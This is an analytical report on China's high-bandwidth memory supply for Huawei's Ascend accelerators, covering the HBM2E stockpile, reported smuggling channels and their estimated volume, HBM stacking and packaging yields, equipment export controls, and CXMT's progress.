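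Epoch AI expects the stock to last into 2026 and models Huawei as using all of it that year. At the 2025 production rate of about 50,000 910Cs a month, enough memory for 280,000 to 430,000 chips would last five and a half to eight and a half months, running out between mid-June and mid-September. The lowest figure in the table would last less than a month and the highest nearly 11 months. Huawei could also have made the stock last longer by building fewer 910Cs.

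Recent reports are consistent with the stockpile running out during 2026 but don't prove it. The 910C had reportedly sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). TrendForce reported that the price of a 910C board rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. But the price of the 950PR rose by an even larger percentage, and Epoch AI thinks that chip doesn't use HBM at all. Strong demand and high prices for all types of memory could explain both increases.

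Prices for chips that need newer memory have risen quickly too. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). In November, Huawei was asking some customers to find their own HBM, as Stan reported in *HBM smuggling* (2026), citing The Information. These are signs of a severe shortage, but mainly of HBM3 and HBM3E, so Huawei could still have some HBM2E left.

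The stockpile now seems more likely to run out sometime in 2026 than by the end of 2025, though the earlier date remains possible because the 910Cs on sale in 2026 could have been finished the year before. Huawei has not published its inventory, and it also ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer, as Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Finding HBM2E in further teardowns of 910Cs that Huawei packaged late in 2026 could help settle the date.

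## How much foreign memory has reached China since the controls?

Foreign HBM has continued to reach China since the ban, but nobody has published a count. Epoch AI makes the most explicit estimate, which it calls "highly speculative". It thinks smuggled memory could supply about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. That is 5% of the 1.5 million Ascends it expects Huawei to make that year, but a quarter of the 950DTs, which can't use the old HBM2E. At the price a Shenzhen broker quoted in November 2026, the same money would buy less than a tenth as much memory.

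### The reported channels

The most detailed account of the trade, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026), describes smugglers using the exclusion for memory packaged with a processor. According to Stan's summary of that account, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (2026), one smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to want. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary chips. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops recover the memory. Many stacks break along the way, so Chinese chipmakers can use fewer than the packaging companies ship.

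Other memory arrives by resale through third countries. People in the industry told SemiAnalysis that Chinese companies buy through foreign offices or partner firms (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). Some packaging contractors and intermediaries also seem to help by shipping partly assembled modules that exporters don't have to treat as finished accelerators.

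Brokers then sell the memory inside China. Three people told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers had increasingly relied on this grey market since December 2024 and typically paid several times the price abroad (*China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026).

These accounts are much better evidence that the trade exists than of its size. The Information acknowledged that the full extent of the trade was unclear. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* notes that the account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules.

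Cambricon's next chip, provisionally called the 690, is weaker but separate evidence. The Chinese brokerage Guohai Securities wrote in August 2026 that the chip had entered mass production early in the year with 196 GB of HBM3, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. CXMT was making very little HBM then, and most of the Samsung stockpile was HBM2E. If Guohai is right, much of the 690's memory probably came from abroad, though Cambricon could have bought it before the ban.

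### The CoAsia and Faraday allegations

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia Electronics, which it described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design services company. Faraday allegedly had a packaging contractor, SPIL, attach the memory to a cheap processor die, then shipped the assembled chips to China, where buyers could recover the memory. As evidence, SemiAnalysis cited a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue at the start of 2025, just after the controls took effect.

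Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover HBM from such a package, TechRadar reports. The Information's account of the workshops casts doubt on that claim, but it doesn't show that Faraday's own customers recovered any memory.

The arrangement's legality is also disputed. Patel and colleagues called it technically allowed. TechRadar argues that the exclusion shouldn't apply, because these packages are valuable almost entirely for their memory.

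By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this flow had stopped. They credited their own disclosures, made privately in January and publicly later, but warned that there could be other sources. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3. The two reports are compatible because the first concerned two companies and HBM2E, and HBM3 is a newer generation that could arrive by other routes.

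### Estimating volume from revenue

CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats any revenue above their normal level as income from smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. It then divides Huawei's share by the 96 GB in the smaller version of the 950DT.

Working backwards from 80,000 chips shows how much memory and money this involves:

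- **Memory in the finished chips:** 80,000 × 96 GB = 7.7 million GB, or 320,000 stacks of 24 GB.
- **Memory reaching China:** 320,000 ÷ 0.8 = 400,000 stacks, worth $144 million at $15 per GB.
- **With packaging losses:** 400,000 ÷ 0.8 = 500,000 stacks, worth $180 million, if Epoch AI applies the same 80% packaging yield here as it does to the stockpile.

This is small compared with the 13 million stacks that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies acquired earlier, and too small to check against Samsung's accounts. Even $180 million spread over a year is only 2% of what Bernstein thinks Samsung earned from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

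Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is larger, at enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 1.5 million to 1.9 million stacks of 16 GB by the same arithmetic. The 1.6 million stacks that SemiAnalysis attributes to other suppliers or methods of shipment fall within this range. The match could be a coincidence, but it adds to the suspicion that Epoch AI has counted some memory twice.

The type of memory is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but SemiAnalysis's allegation against CoAsia and Faraday concerned HBM2E. If the excess revenue in 2026 also came from HBM2E, none of that memory would suit the 950DT, but Huawei could use it to make about 60,000 910Cs.

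Revenue is a poor guide to smuggling in 2026 because ordinary memory has become so expensive. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, CXMT's average DRAM price rose 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters, reaching more than four times its second-quarter 2025 level by early 2026. CXMT's prices were only 5% to 10% below those of the three leading makers, so their prices presumably rose steeply too. If CoAsia also sells ordinary Samsung memory, its revenue could have climbed far above the old baseline without any smuggling.

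Adding the two companies' excess revenue could also count the same stack twice, once when CoAsia sells it to Faraday and again when Faraday resells it. Epoch AI doesn't mention correcting for this. But its method also leaves out all memory that arrives through other companies, which would include the HBM3 that Wang and colleagues describe if it came through third countries. The estimate could be too high for CoAsia and Faraday but still too low for China as a whole.

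### What a higher price does to the estimate

The Shenzhen broker told The Information that "a single HBM3E unit" cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Secondary accounts differ on what a unit is. *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한승곤, 2026) gives the price for one HBM chip, while TechRadar gives it for a stack.

The price of the finished accelerator indicates that the $4,000 unit is a stack rather than a die. A 96 GB 950DT with 3 GB dies contains 32 dies, which would cost $128,000 at $4,000 each. That is more than three times the roughly $37,000 that Huawei was quoting for the whole card in September. Four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's price, which is plausible because Grunewald and Akula say HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

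At $4,000 per stack, memory costs $167 per GB for a 24 GB stack and $111 per GB for a 36 GB stack, about 7 to 11 times the $15 per GB that Epoch AI assumes. At $15 per GB, the same stacks would cost $360 and $540, which fits the broker's "several hundred dollars" for late 2025. Epoch AI's price therefore seems reasonable for 2025 but far too low for November 2026. Epoch AI itself calls $15 "very conservative" in its cost estimate for a hypothetical 2028 scenario.

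In the table, spending is fixed at $180 million and only the price varies. The figures are based on the assumptions that Huawei gets 80% of the stacks, 80% of packaged chips work, and each 950DT uses four stacks.

| Price per stack | Price per GB for a 24 GB stack | Stacks bought | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360 | $15 | 500,000 | 80,000 |
| $1,000 | $42 | 180,000 | 29,000 |
| $2,000 | $83 | 90,000 | 14,000 |
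| $4,000 | $167 | 45,000 | 7,000 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for 2026 as a whole. Prices were apparently much lower a year before the broker spoke, so smugglers may have bought a good part of the year's memory for less than $4,000 a stack. The broker also quoted the price at the end of the chain. A distributor such as CoAsia would receive only part of it, because it also has to cover the smuggler, the couriers, the workshop, the broker and the stacks that break. Epoch AI's calculation should use the distributor's price, which no public source gives.

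Breakage reduces the number of chips further. If workshops ruined 30% of the stacks, the 80,000 chips in the first row would fall to 56,000 and the 29,000 in the second to about 20,000. Epoch AI doesn't mention a separate allowance for this loss. On these assumptions, the two companies' excess revenue would support between a few thousand and 80,000 950DTs, with the middle of that range more likely than either end.

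### Signs of scarcity

Huawei asked some customers to find their own HBM for the Ascend 960DT, a chip in its 2027 generation. This request is among the strongest evidence of a shortage. Huawei told some customers that the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, according to Stan's summary of The Information's report.

If the report is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese memory makers to meet its needs in 2027. The report also suggests that Huawei expects to have more processor dies than it has memory for, since customers would otherwise have little reason to bring their own. The ban covers all buyers in China, so these customers have no better legal access than Huawei does. They would take on the cost and risk of finding the memory, and the report doesn't show that any have succeeded.

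Accelerator prices also point to a shortage, though less specifically. Reuters reported that the price increases of 20% to 50% at Huawei and Cambricon extended to the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, and its sources blamed the cost of HBM. Cambricon did not directly deny raising prices, but said that it had not announced any increase and told investors to rely on its official filings.

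The price of the 950DT rose by roughly 42,000 to 83,000 yuan ($6,200 to $12,400) in two months. If Huawei was only passing on the higher cost of four stacks, each stack had become $1,600 to $3,100 more expensive. That is consistent with the broker's account of a rise from several hundred dollars to $4,000 over a year. But Huawei could also have raised prices because demand was very strong and customers would pay more. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 units and diverted chips it had meant to use itself.

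Neither type of evidence shows how much memory is reaching China. The grey-market price could have risen because smugglers were bringing in less memory, because Chinese chipmakers wanted more, or both.

### Enforcement and the suppliers' incentives

Seizures and court records could provide firmer figures, but the best-known recent cases involve Nvidia chips and servers rather than HBM alone. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving a US-based network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China (The Wire China, 2026). In March 2026, the Taipei Times (2026) reported on the indictment of three people for allegedly routing Nvidia servers to China through Taiwan and a Southeast Asian company. A researcher citing the indictment put the transactions at more than $2.5 billion since 2024. As with legal H200 sales, the HBM in these servers does not add to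 Ascend production.

South Korean police arrested a former employee of an SK Hynix subcontractor at Incheon airport on suspicion of taking the company's HBM packaging technology to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected SK hynix HBM tech leaker arrested boarding flight to China*.

Taiwan added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export control list in June 2025, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). This makes direct sales harder, but smugglers who use intermediaries don't have to name Huawei as the buyer. Grunewald and Akula want the Bureau of Industry and Security to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly supplied HBM in lightly assembled products, but they doubt that the Bureau has the resources to counter such a profitable trade.

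The global shortage may do more than enforcement to limit the memory makers' own sales to China. In late 2024, Samsung had HBM that it struggled to sell elsewhere, so losing China would have been costly. By 2026, all three makers had more demand than they could meet, and an illegal sale would risk penalties for little extra profit. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the companies even less willing to break the rules, and forecast that DRAM supply will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low- to mid-teens percentage in 2027. Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027.

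Because of the shortage, an intermediary who can buy a stack at the ordinary contract price and sell it in Shenzhen for $4,000 has much more to gain than a year earlier. But the makers are short of memory even for their largest customers, so an obscure chip design firm that orders HBM3E in volume is likely to wait longer and attract more questions.

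## How are stacks made and packaged, and where is output lost?

Chinese factories have to make whatever memory Chinese companies can't buy or smuggle, and so far they lose most of what they start. SemiAnalysis estimates that about a quarter of the DRAM dies CXMT makes for HBM end up in a working stack. Its figures show that CXMT loses far more dies before stacking begins than during stacking, even though stacking is known as the hard part. Some of the finished stacks are then lost when packaging companies join them to processors.

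### From bare wafer to tested die

An HBM die starts out much like any other DRAM die, but it is larger because it needs room for the vias that carry data and power up the stack. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary server and PC memory, holds 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 holds 0.16. At those densities, a 2 GB die takes up 54 square millimetres as DDR4 and 100 as HBM3, so a wafer has room for about half as many HBM3 dies.

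To make the vias, the factory etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, alternating short bursts of etching with a step that protects the walls so that the holes stay vertical. It then coats each hole with an insulating layer, a barrier layer and a thin seed layer, fills it with copper by electroplating and polishes away the excess, as the review *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass* describes. An empty pocket in the copper can break the connection. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, a toolmaker's account of its own product, explains that uneven patterns on the wafer distort the plating current, so some holes fill differently from others. The company's plating machine handles vias less than 3 microns wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide.

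At this stage the vias stop partway through the silicon. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds the back to thin the wafer from 775 microns to tens of microns, and etches it to expose the copper ends of the vias. It then adds tiny solder bumps to both faces. The top die in the stack has nothing above it to connect to, so it needs no vias and has bumps on one side only. It also stays thicker to survive handling.

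An HBM line differs from an ordinary DRAM line mainly by adding vias and extra bumps. Patel, Xie and Bennett call the via tools the main bottleneck in converting a DRAM line to HBM, which is why the industry now often states HBM capacity as via capacity.

The factory also tests the dies electrically, a step called wafer sort, and cuts the wafer up. The order of thinning, cutting and testing varies. In SK Hynix's process, as ServeTheHome outlines it, cutting and testing come last. In the yield figures below, the front end is everything up to wafer sort, and the back end is stacking and the work after it.

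### Two ways to join the layers

A bonding machine then stacks the good dies. The vias are about 40 microns apart, so the machine must align each die to within a few microns or better and press on it evenly. A slight tilt or bend in one layer carries over to the layers above.

The three large HBM makers use two methods to fix the dies in place. Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). They put a film between the dies, then heat and press each layer in turn, so the bumps join while the film fills the space around them. SK hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It assembles the stack and melts all the bumps together in an oven. According to SK hynix, it then injects a liquid between the dies that hardens into a protective filling.

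Mass reflow is faster because it replaces a separate press for every layer with one heating step and one moulding step, and many stacks can go through together. It also keeps the memory cooler, which matters because DRAM works poorly when hot. Moon, Kim and colleagues at SK Hynix built 8-high stacks by mass reflow and measured a peak chip temperature 14°C lower than in film-bonded stacks under the same operating conditions, although the company was testing its own preferred method. The drawback is warping. Pressing each layer holds the thin die flat while it bonds, so without that step SK Hynix had to find other ways to keep dies flat. SK Hynix also relies on a proprietary filling material that it developed with a supplier, Namics. The method seems to work for taller stacks too, since TrendForce reported in January 2026 that SK Hynix would keep it for 16-high HBM4.

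Sources disagree about which method CXMT uses. In November 2025, the DIGITIMES article *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that CXMT would make HBM3 by mass reflow. Seven months later, Wang and colleagues still called the choice between the two methods "debatable". DIGITIMES was describing a plan, and CXMT could have changed it or tried both methods.

Whether CXMT uses film or mass reflow matters mostly for equipment. With film, output depends heavily on how many thermal compression bonders CXMT has, since every layer of every stack occupies one for a full heating cycle. Mass reflow would ease that limit, but CXMT would still need accurate bonders, as well as a filling material as good as the one from Namics. SK Hynix, which uses mass reflow, bought all of its bonders from one South Korean company, Hanmi, until late 2024. When Hanmi withdrew its service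 engineers in a dispute in April 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett thought SK Hynix was at most months away from being unable to ship.

After joining the dies and filling the gaps, the maker tests the whole stack before selling it. CXMT started buying equipment for this test and for making vias in the third quarter of 2024, according to a Chinese report that TrendForce summarised.

### The yield arithmetic

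Wang and colleagues model CXMT's 8-high HBM3 with a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%:

overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%

These are an outside firm's modelling assumptions, not production data from CXMT. They are close to the 20% to 30% yield that *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports for CXMT's newer HBM3E, citing Reuters, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

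The front-end yield appears only once in the formula, even though a stack has eight DRAM dies, because CXMT can discard bad dies before stacking. *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for chip bonding, makes the same point about mounting verified dies on base dies that are known to work. If CXMT instead bonded whole wafers together and cut them up afterwards, it could not keep bad dies out of the stacks. The standard formula for that method, given in *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018), multiplies the yields of all the layers. With eight layers at 35% each, about one stack in 4,400 would contain no bad die.

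Bonding losses do compound, because a failed bond usually ruins the good dies already in the stack. Patel, Xie and Bennett give a simplified rule:

stacking yield = (yield per layer) ^ (number of bonds)

An 8-high stack on a base die has eight bonds. If each bond has a 99% chance of succeeding, 92% of stacks work. For 12-high stacks made the same way, the figure would be 89%, though the article gives 87%.

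Applying the rule to CXMT gives a rough estimate of how much output would be lost with taller stacks. This illustration assumes that all the back-end loss comes from bonding individual layers. A 70% yield for eight-layer stacks then implies 95.6% per layer, so 12-layer stacks would yield about 59%. With front-end yield still at 35%, overall yield would fall from 25% to 21%, and each finished gigabyte would require about 20% more dies.

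The true yield for 12-high stacks could be higher or lower than 59%. Some losses, such as those from a bad base die or damage during moulding, are no more likely in a taller stack. If all of CXMT's losses were like that, a 12-high stack would also yield 70%. But small defects that do no harm in a short stack can add up in a tall one. The dies also have to be thinner to fit 12 within the standard height, and thin dies bend and crack more easily. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's overall yield to be lower for 12-high HBM3 and HBM3E but give no number.

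Even a 95.6% yield per layer is hard to achieve. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages with several chips, calculates assembly yield partly by raising the chance that one connection works to the power of the number of connections. If each layer had 5,000 bumps and one bad bump ruined the stack, reaching 95.6% would require that no more than about 9 bumps in a million fail. Spare connections allow a higher failure rate in practice.

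### Why so many dies fail before stacking

Making one working 8-high stack takes about 33 printed dies at these yields. About 21 fail the wafer sort, and 3 or 4 good ones are lost in stacks that don't work. The front end therefore loses roughly six times as many dies as the back end.

Size explains only part of this. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives a common formula for the effect:

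die yield = (1 + D × S ÷ c) ^ −c

Here D is the number of defects per unit area, S is the die area, and c describes how much the defects cluster. Suppose CXMT's ordinary DRAM dies yield 80%, a little below the 85% to 90% that Wang and colleagues consider mature for this process, and c is 3. Making the die 1.85 times as large, the ratio between SK Hynix's two products, lowers the yield to 67%. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* puts HBM3 dies at three to four times the size of ordinary ones, but even a die 3.5 times as large would yield 49%, well above 35%.

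If the 35% figure is right, either CXMT's ordinary yields are much worse than 80% or something specific to HBM is causing dies to fail that would work as ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues point to HBM's stricter performance requirements for each memory cell. Patel, Xie and Bennett emphasise the vias, which have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack, especially when the memory refreshes its contents.

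The established makers also had lower yields earlier on. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"* (2024) put industry yields for HBM3E vias at around 40% to 60% before SK Hynix approached 80%. Reuters reported a lower figure for SK Hynix, 70%, in 2026. Comparisons between firms are rough because companies may not all count the same losses, but the gap between CXMT and SK Hynix is so wide that different definitions are unlikely to explain all of it.

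CXMT would also gain more from improving its front-end yield than its back-end yield. Raising front-end yield by 15 percentage points, from 35% to 50%, would increase stack output by 43%. The same increase in back-end yield, from 70% to 85%, would add 21%.

Wang and colleagues call die stacking "the major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM. They may mean it is the hardest step to learn, since CXMT has made DRAM for years but has little experience of stacking it. They also expect stacking to become a larger problem with 12-high stacks and HBM3E, which CXMT's customers want. They report that even the leading makers are still cracking dies in 12-high HBM4. Ten months earlier, Patel, Xie and Bennett, also writing for SemiAnalysis, thought the front end was the bigger yield problem for the industry as a whole. SemiAnalysis's modelled figures for the 8-high product also show more yield lost in the front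 end than in stacking.

### Which tools China can buy or make

The table shows who makes the equipment for each step. The information on foreign makers and control status comes mainly from Epoch AI's list of equipment for stacking processor dies, a process that shares many steps with HBM production. The row on bump bonding relies on SemiAnalysis.

| Step | Main foreign makers | Do US controls cover the tool? | Chinese alternatives |
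|---|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly: Lam's tools, but not Tokyo Electron's | AMEC, Naura |
| Lining and filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes | Naura |
| Thinning | DISCO, Accretech | To a limited extent | Hwatsing |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No | None reported |
| Cutting the wafer | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA | No | AMEC, in customer trials |
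| Bonding with solder bumps | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha | Yes, for Hanmi's HBM3 bonders | U-Precision, details unclear |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, EV Group, Applied Materials | No | Naura, Maxwell |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No | None reported |

A "no" means only that no control names that type of tool. The restrictions on equipping advanced DRAM factories can still apply.

The export controls are strictest on via tools, which CXMT needs most to convert ordinary DRAM lines. It is unclear how well the controls work. Epoch AI lists lining and filling tools as controlled, including Tokyo Electron's. But Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading via equipment from Japanese suppliers, and the US rule exempts exports from Japan. They also said that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its standard lines, so a large part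 of the expansion was still to come.

The restriction on bonders seems to matter less. Patel and colleagues don't consider Hanmi's latest machines essential, because CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. This argument is weaker for large volumes, because CXMT would have to buy more of the slower machines, which may be hard to find. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Hanmi's warning that worldwide demand for its bonding equipment could exceed supply from 2027.

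Chinese toolmakers are trying to fill the gaps, with uneven results. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready their HBM tools were for mass production. By September there was somewhat more to go on, according to 박유민 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews:

- **Hwatsing** had supplied polishing machines to a major Chinese memory maker's HBM line and shipped its first thinning machine for advanced memory.
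- **Naura**, China's largest toolmaker, had launched a copper-plating machine for vias and two hybrid bonders. One of the bonders had reached a customer.
- **AMEC**, which already sells via etchers, had a machine for cutting wafers in trials with major Chinese customers. It wants to cover at least 70% of the types of tool used in advanced packaging within five years.

Only Hwatsing's polishers were clearly in use on an HBM line. The other tools may follow, but a factory usually has to retune its process when it changes equipment. Tom's Hardware expects yields to improve more slowly if Chinese memory makers switch to all-new domestic tools, particularly if they lack good inspection and testing machines.

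Chinese companies are buying many of the foreign tools that export controls don't cover. Epoch AI notes that Besi, the leading maker of hybrid bonders that attach single dies to a wafer, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. CXMT's current stacks use solder bumps rather than hybrid bonding, so these purchases are more relevant to later products, including the stacked processor dies Huawei plans.

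### Mounting the stacks beside the processor

To put finished stacks into an accelerator, the packaging company solders them and the processor dies onto an interposer, fills the gaps underneath, and attaches the assembly to a larger base that connects to the circuit board. The connections to a silicon interposer are closely spaced. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) assumes a bump every 45 microns, compared with every 110 microns for a cheaper organic interposer.

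The packaging yields of 70% to 80% used in the stockpile estimates are mostly assumptions. Only CSIS presents its figure, roughly 75% for the Ascend 910C, as a yield from actual production, and that figure is second-hand.

It also describes the 910C, which differs from Huawei's newer chips. The 910C has ten main parts: two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks. The 950DT has six, with two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and four stacks. If every part were equally likely to spoil the package, a yield of 70% to 80% with ten parts would become 81% to 87% with six. The 950DT may contain additional dies for input and output, which would reduce this advantage. It will also use newer and less proven memory when the stacks come from CXMT. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's performance gains after the 950DT, up to 2028, to come from larger packages with more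 silicon, which have more ways to fail.

When a package fails, its memory is lost too, even though the stacks worked when tested before assembly. Solder and hardened filling hold them in place beside the processor, which may be the only faulty part. At an 80% yield, Huawei needs five stacks for every four that reach a customer in a 950DT, and at 70% it needs 5.7. At the Shenzhen broker's price, one failed 950DT wastes $16,000 of memory, so Huawei has a growing reason to try recovering stacks from its failed packages, as the smugglers' workshops do. But those workshops break many stacks, even though their packages were assembled so that the memory could be removed.

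The next table follows one CXMT wafer through all the steps. It assumes 560 dies of 2 GB per wafer, SemiAnalysis's yields for 8-high HBM3, an accelerator with four stacks, and Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield.

| Stage | Yield of the step | Left from one wafer |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies printed | – | 560 |
| Dies that pass the test | 35% | 196 |
| Stacks begun | – | 24.5 |
| Stacks that work | 70% | 17 |
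| Accelerators begun | – | 4.3 |
| Accelerators that work | 80% | 3.4 |

With no losses, the same wafer would supply 17.5 accelerators. About four-fifths of that output is lost, and wafer sort alone removes 65%.

### Who does the packaging, and how much can they do?

SJ Semiconductor, based in Jiangyin near Shanghai, is the company most closely tied to Huawei's accelerators. Li's *HiSilicon ally SJ Semi taps domestic lithography to scale advanced packaging output* describes it as a major packaging and testing partner of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm. Gartner ranked it tenth in the world and fourth in China among packaging and testing companies in 2024, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). Its prospectus, as reported in gmt8press' *A-share subscription*, says it has mainland China's largest capacity for putting solder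 bumps on 300-millimetre wafers. The company is on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American equipment, and by August 2025 it had received Chinese-made lithography machines for packaging.

The company completed its third plant in Jiangyin in August 2025, according to Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*. TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reported that it won approval for a Shanghai listing in February 2026. It planned to raise 4.8 billion yuan ($700 million), about 4 billion of it for a 3D packaging project. In July 2026 it began building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for AI and data centre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*. Given that start date, the plant is unlikely to add much capacity before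 2028.

China's older packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian, are moving into the same business. Liao writes in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that investors and customers used to see them as conventional assembly firms but now judge them by their prospects in AI chips and HBM. Tongfu has worked closely with CXMT for some time, and Patel and colleagues say Tongfu and JCET are both building capacity to make vias and stack CXMT's wafers. Two smaller companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, package and test memory next to CXMT's factory in Hefei. Xinfeng gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. CXMT is also setting up its own HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai.

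Past output, unlike investment totals, gives a minimum for how many accelerators these companies can package. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. At an 80% yield, its packaging partners must have started about a million packages, nearly all with HBM. Epoch expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but half are 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM. At the same yield, the other 750,000 would require starting about 940,000 packages with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025. The 950PRs also need packaging, though their memory sits farther from the processor and may not require such fine connections. On these figures, capacity for mounting HBM shouldn't limit Huawei's output in 2026.

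### Is packaging a Chinese strength?

Epoch AI thinks HBM packaging is a manageable problem for Chinese companies. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash storage chips, and most bonding tools remain available. Wang and colleagues likewise expect CXMT's packaging difficulties to be "relatively more manageable" because export controls affect packaging less. This is hard to reconcile with their description of stacking as the major obstacle, since HBM packaging is mostly stacking. They may mean that CXMT is far behind but faces fewer outside barriers to catching up.

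"Packaging" can mean assembling dies into a stack or mounting finished stacks beside a processor. Chinese companies have shown that they can mount finished stacks, apparently hundreds of thousands of times a year and at a tolerable yield. But most of those stacks came from Samsung, which had already done the thinning, bonding and testing. Chinese companies have demonstrated far less ability to assemble stacks themselves, which involves joining eight or 12 dies, each thinner than a sheet of paper. JCET presented an HBM3E packaging design with 960 GB/s per stack at the Semicon China trade fair in 2026, but Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company lacks the means to manufacture it and would have to rely on others.

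SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their dies and stack them in-house, while CXMT shares the stacking with several outside companies. Patel and colleagues argue that competition among these companies speeds up development. Sharing the work also means that tightening controls on CXMT alone would leave its partners free to buy tools and do the restricted steps for it. However, when a stack fails its final test, the fault may lie in the die, the via or the bond, and finding it is probably harder when different companies did each part, which could slow learning. Tom's Hardware considers combining all these steps the biggest challenge in increasing HBM output, because one mistake anywhere ruins the whole stack.

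A 70% back-end yield, if CXMT achieves it, is respectable for a newcomer and gives the optimists some support. But it applies to 8-high HBM3, and the 144 GB version of the 950DT needs 12-high stacks. CXMT's yield on 12-high stacks would be a much better measure of China's packaging skill than the number of new plants.

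## How far has CXMT come in making HBM?

CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production in the last two months of 2026. It isn't yet making any generation of HBM in volume. Its yields are poor, and in tests its HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT is much stronger in ordinary DRAM, where record prices have made it very profitable. Those profits could pay for HBM development, but they also give CXMT a reason to keep its wafers for ordinary DRAM.

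### Targets and results

CXMT seems to have reached its first HBM target early. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported in 2024 that the company was already making HBM2 (the generation before HBM2E), which observers had expected in 2026. The volume must have been small, since Wang and colleagues estimate that even at the end of 2025 HBM took only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafer starts.

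CXMT also delivered HBM3 samples on time. In June 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT's surprise HBM3 sprint puts Samsung, SK Hynix on alert* reported that CXMT planned to deliver them by late 2025. Huawei and its partners had received some by October, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. At that time, CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027.

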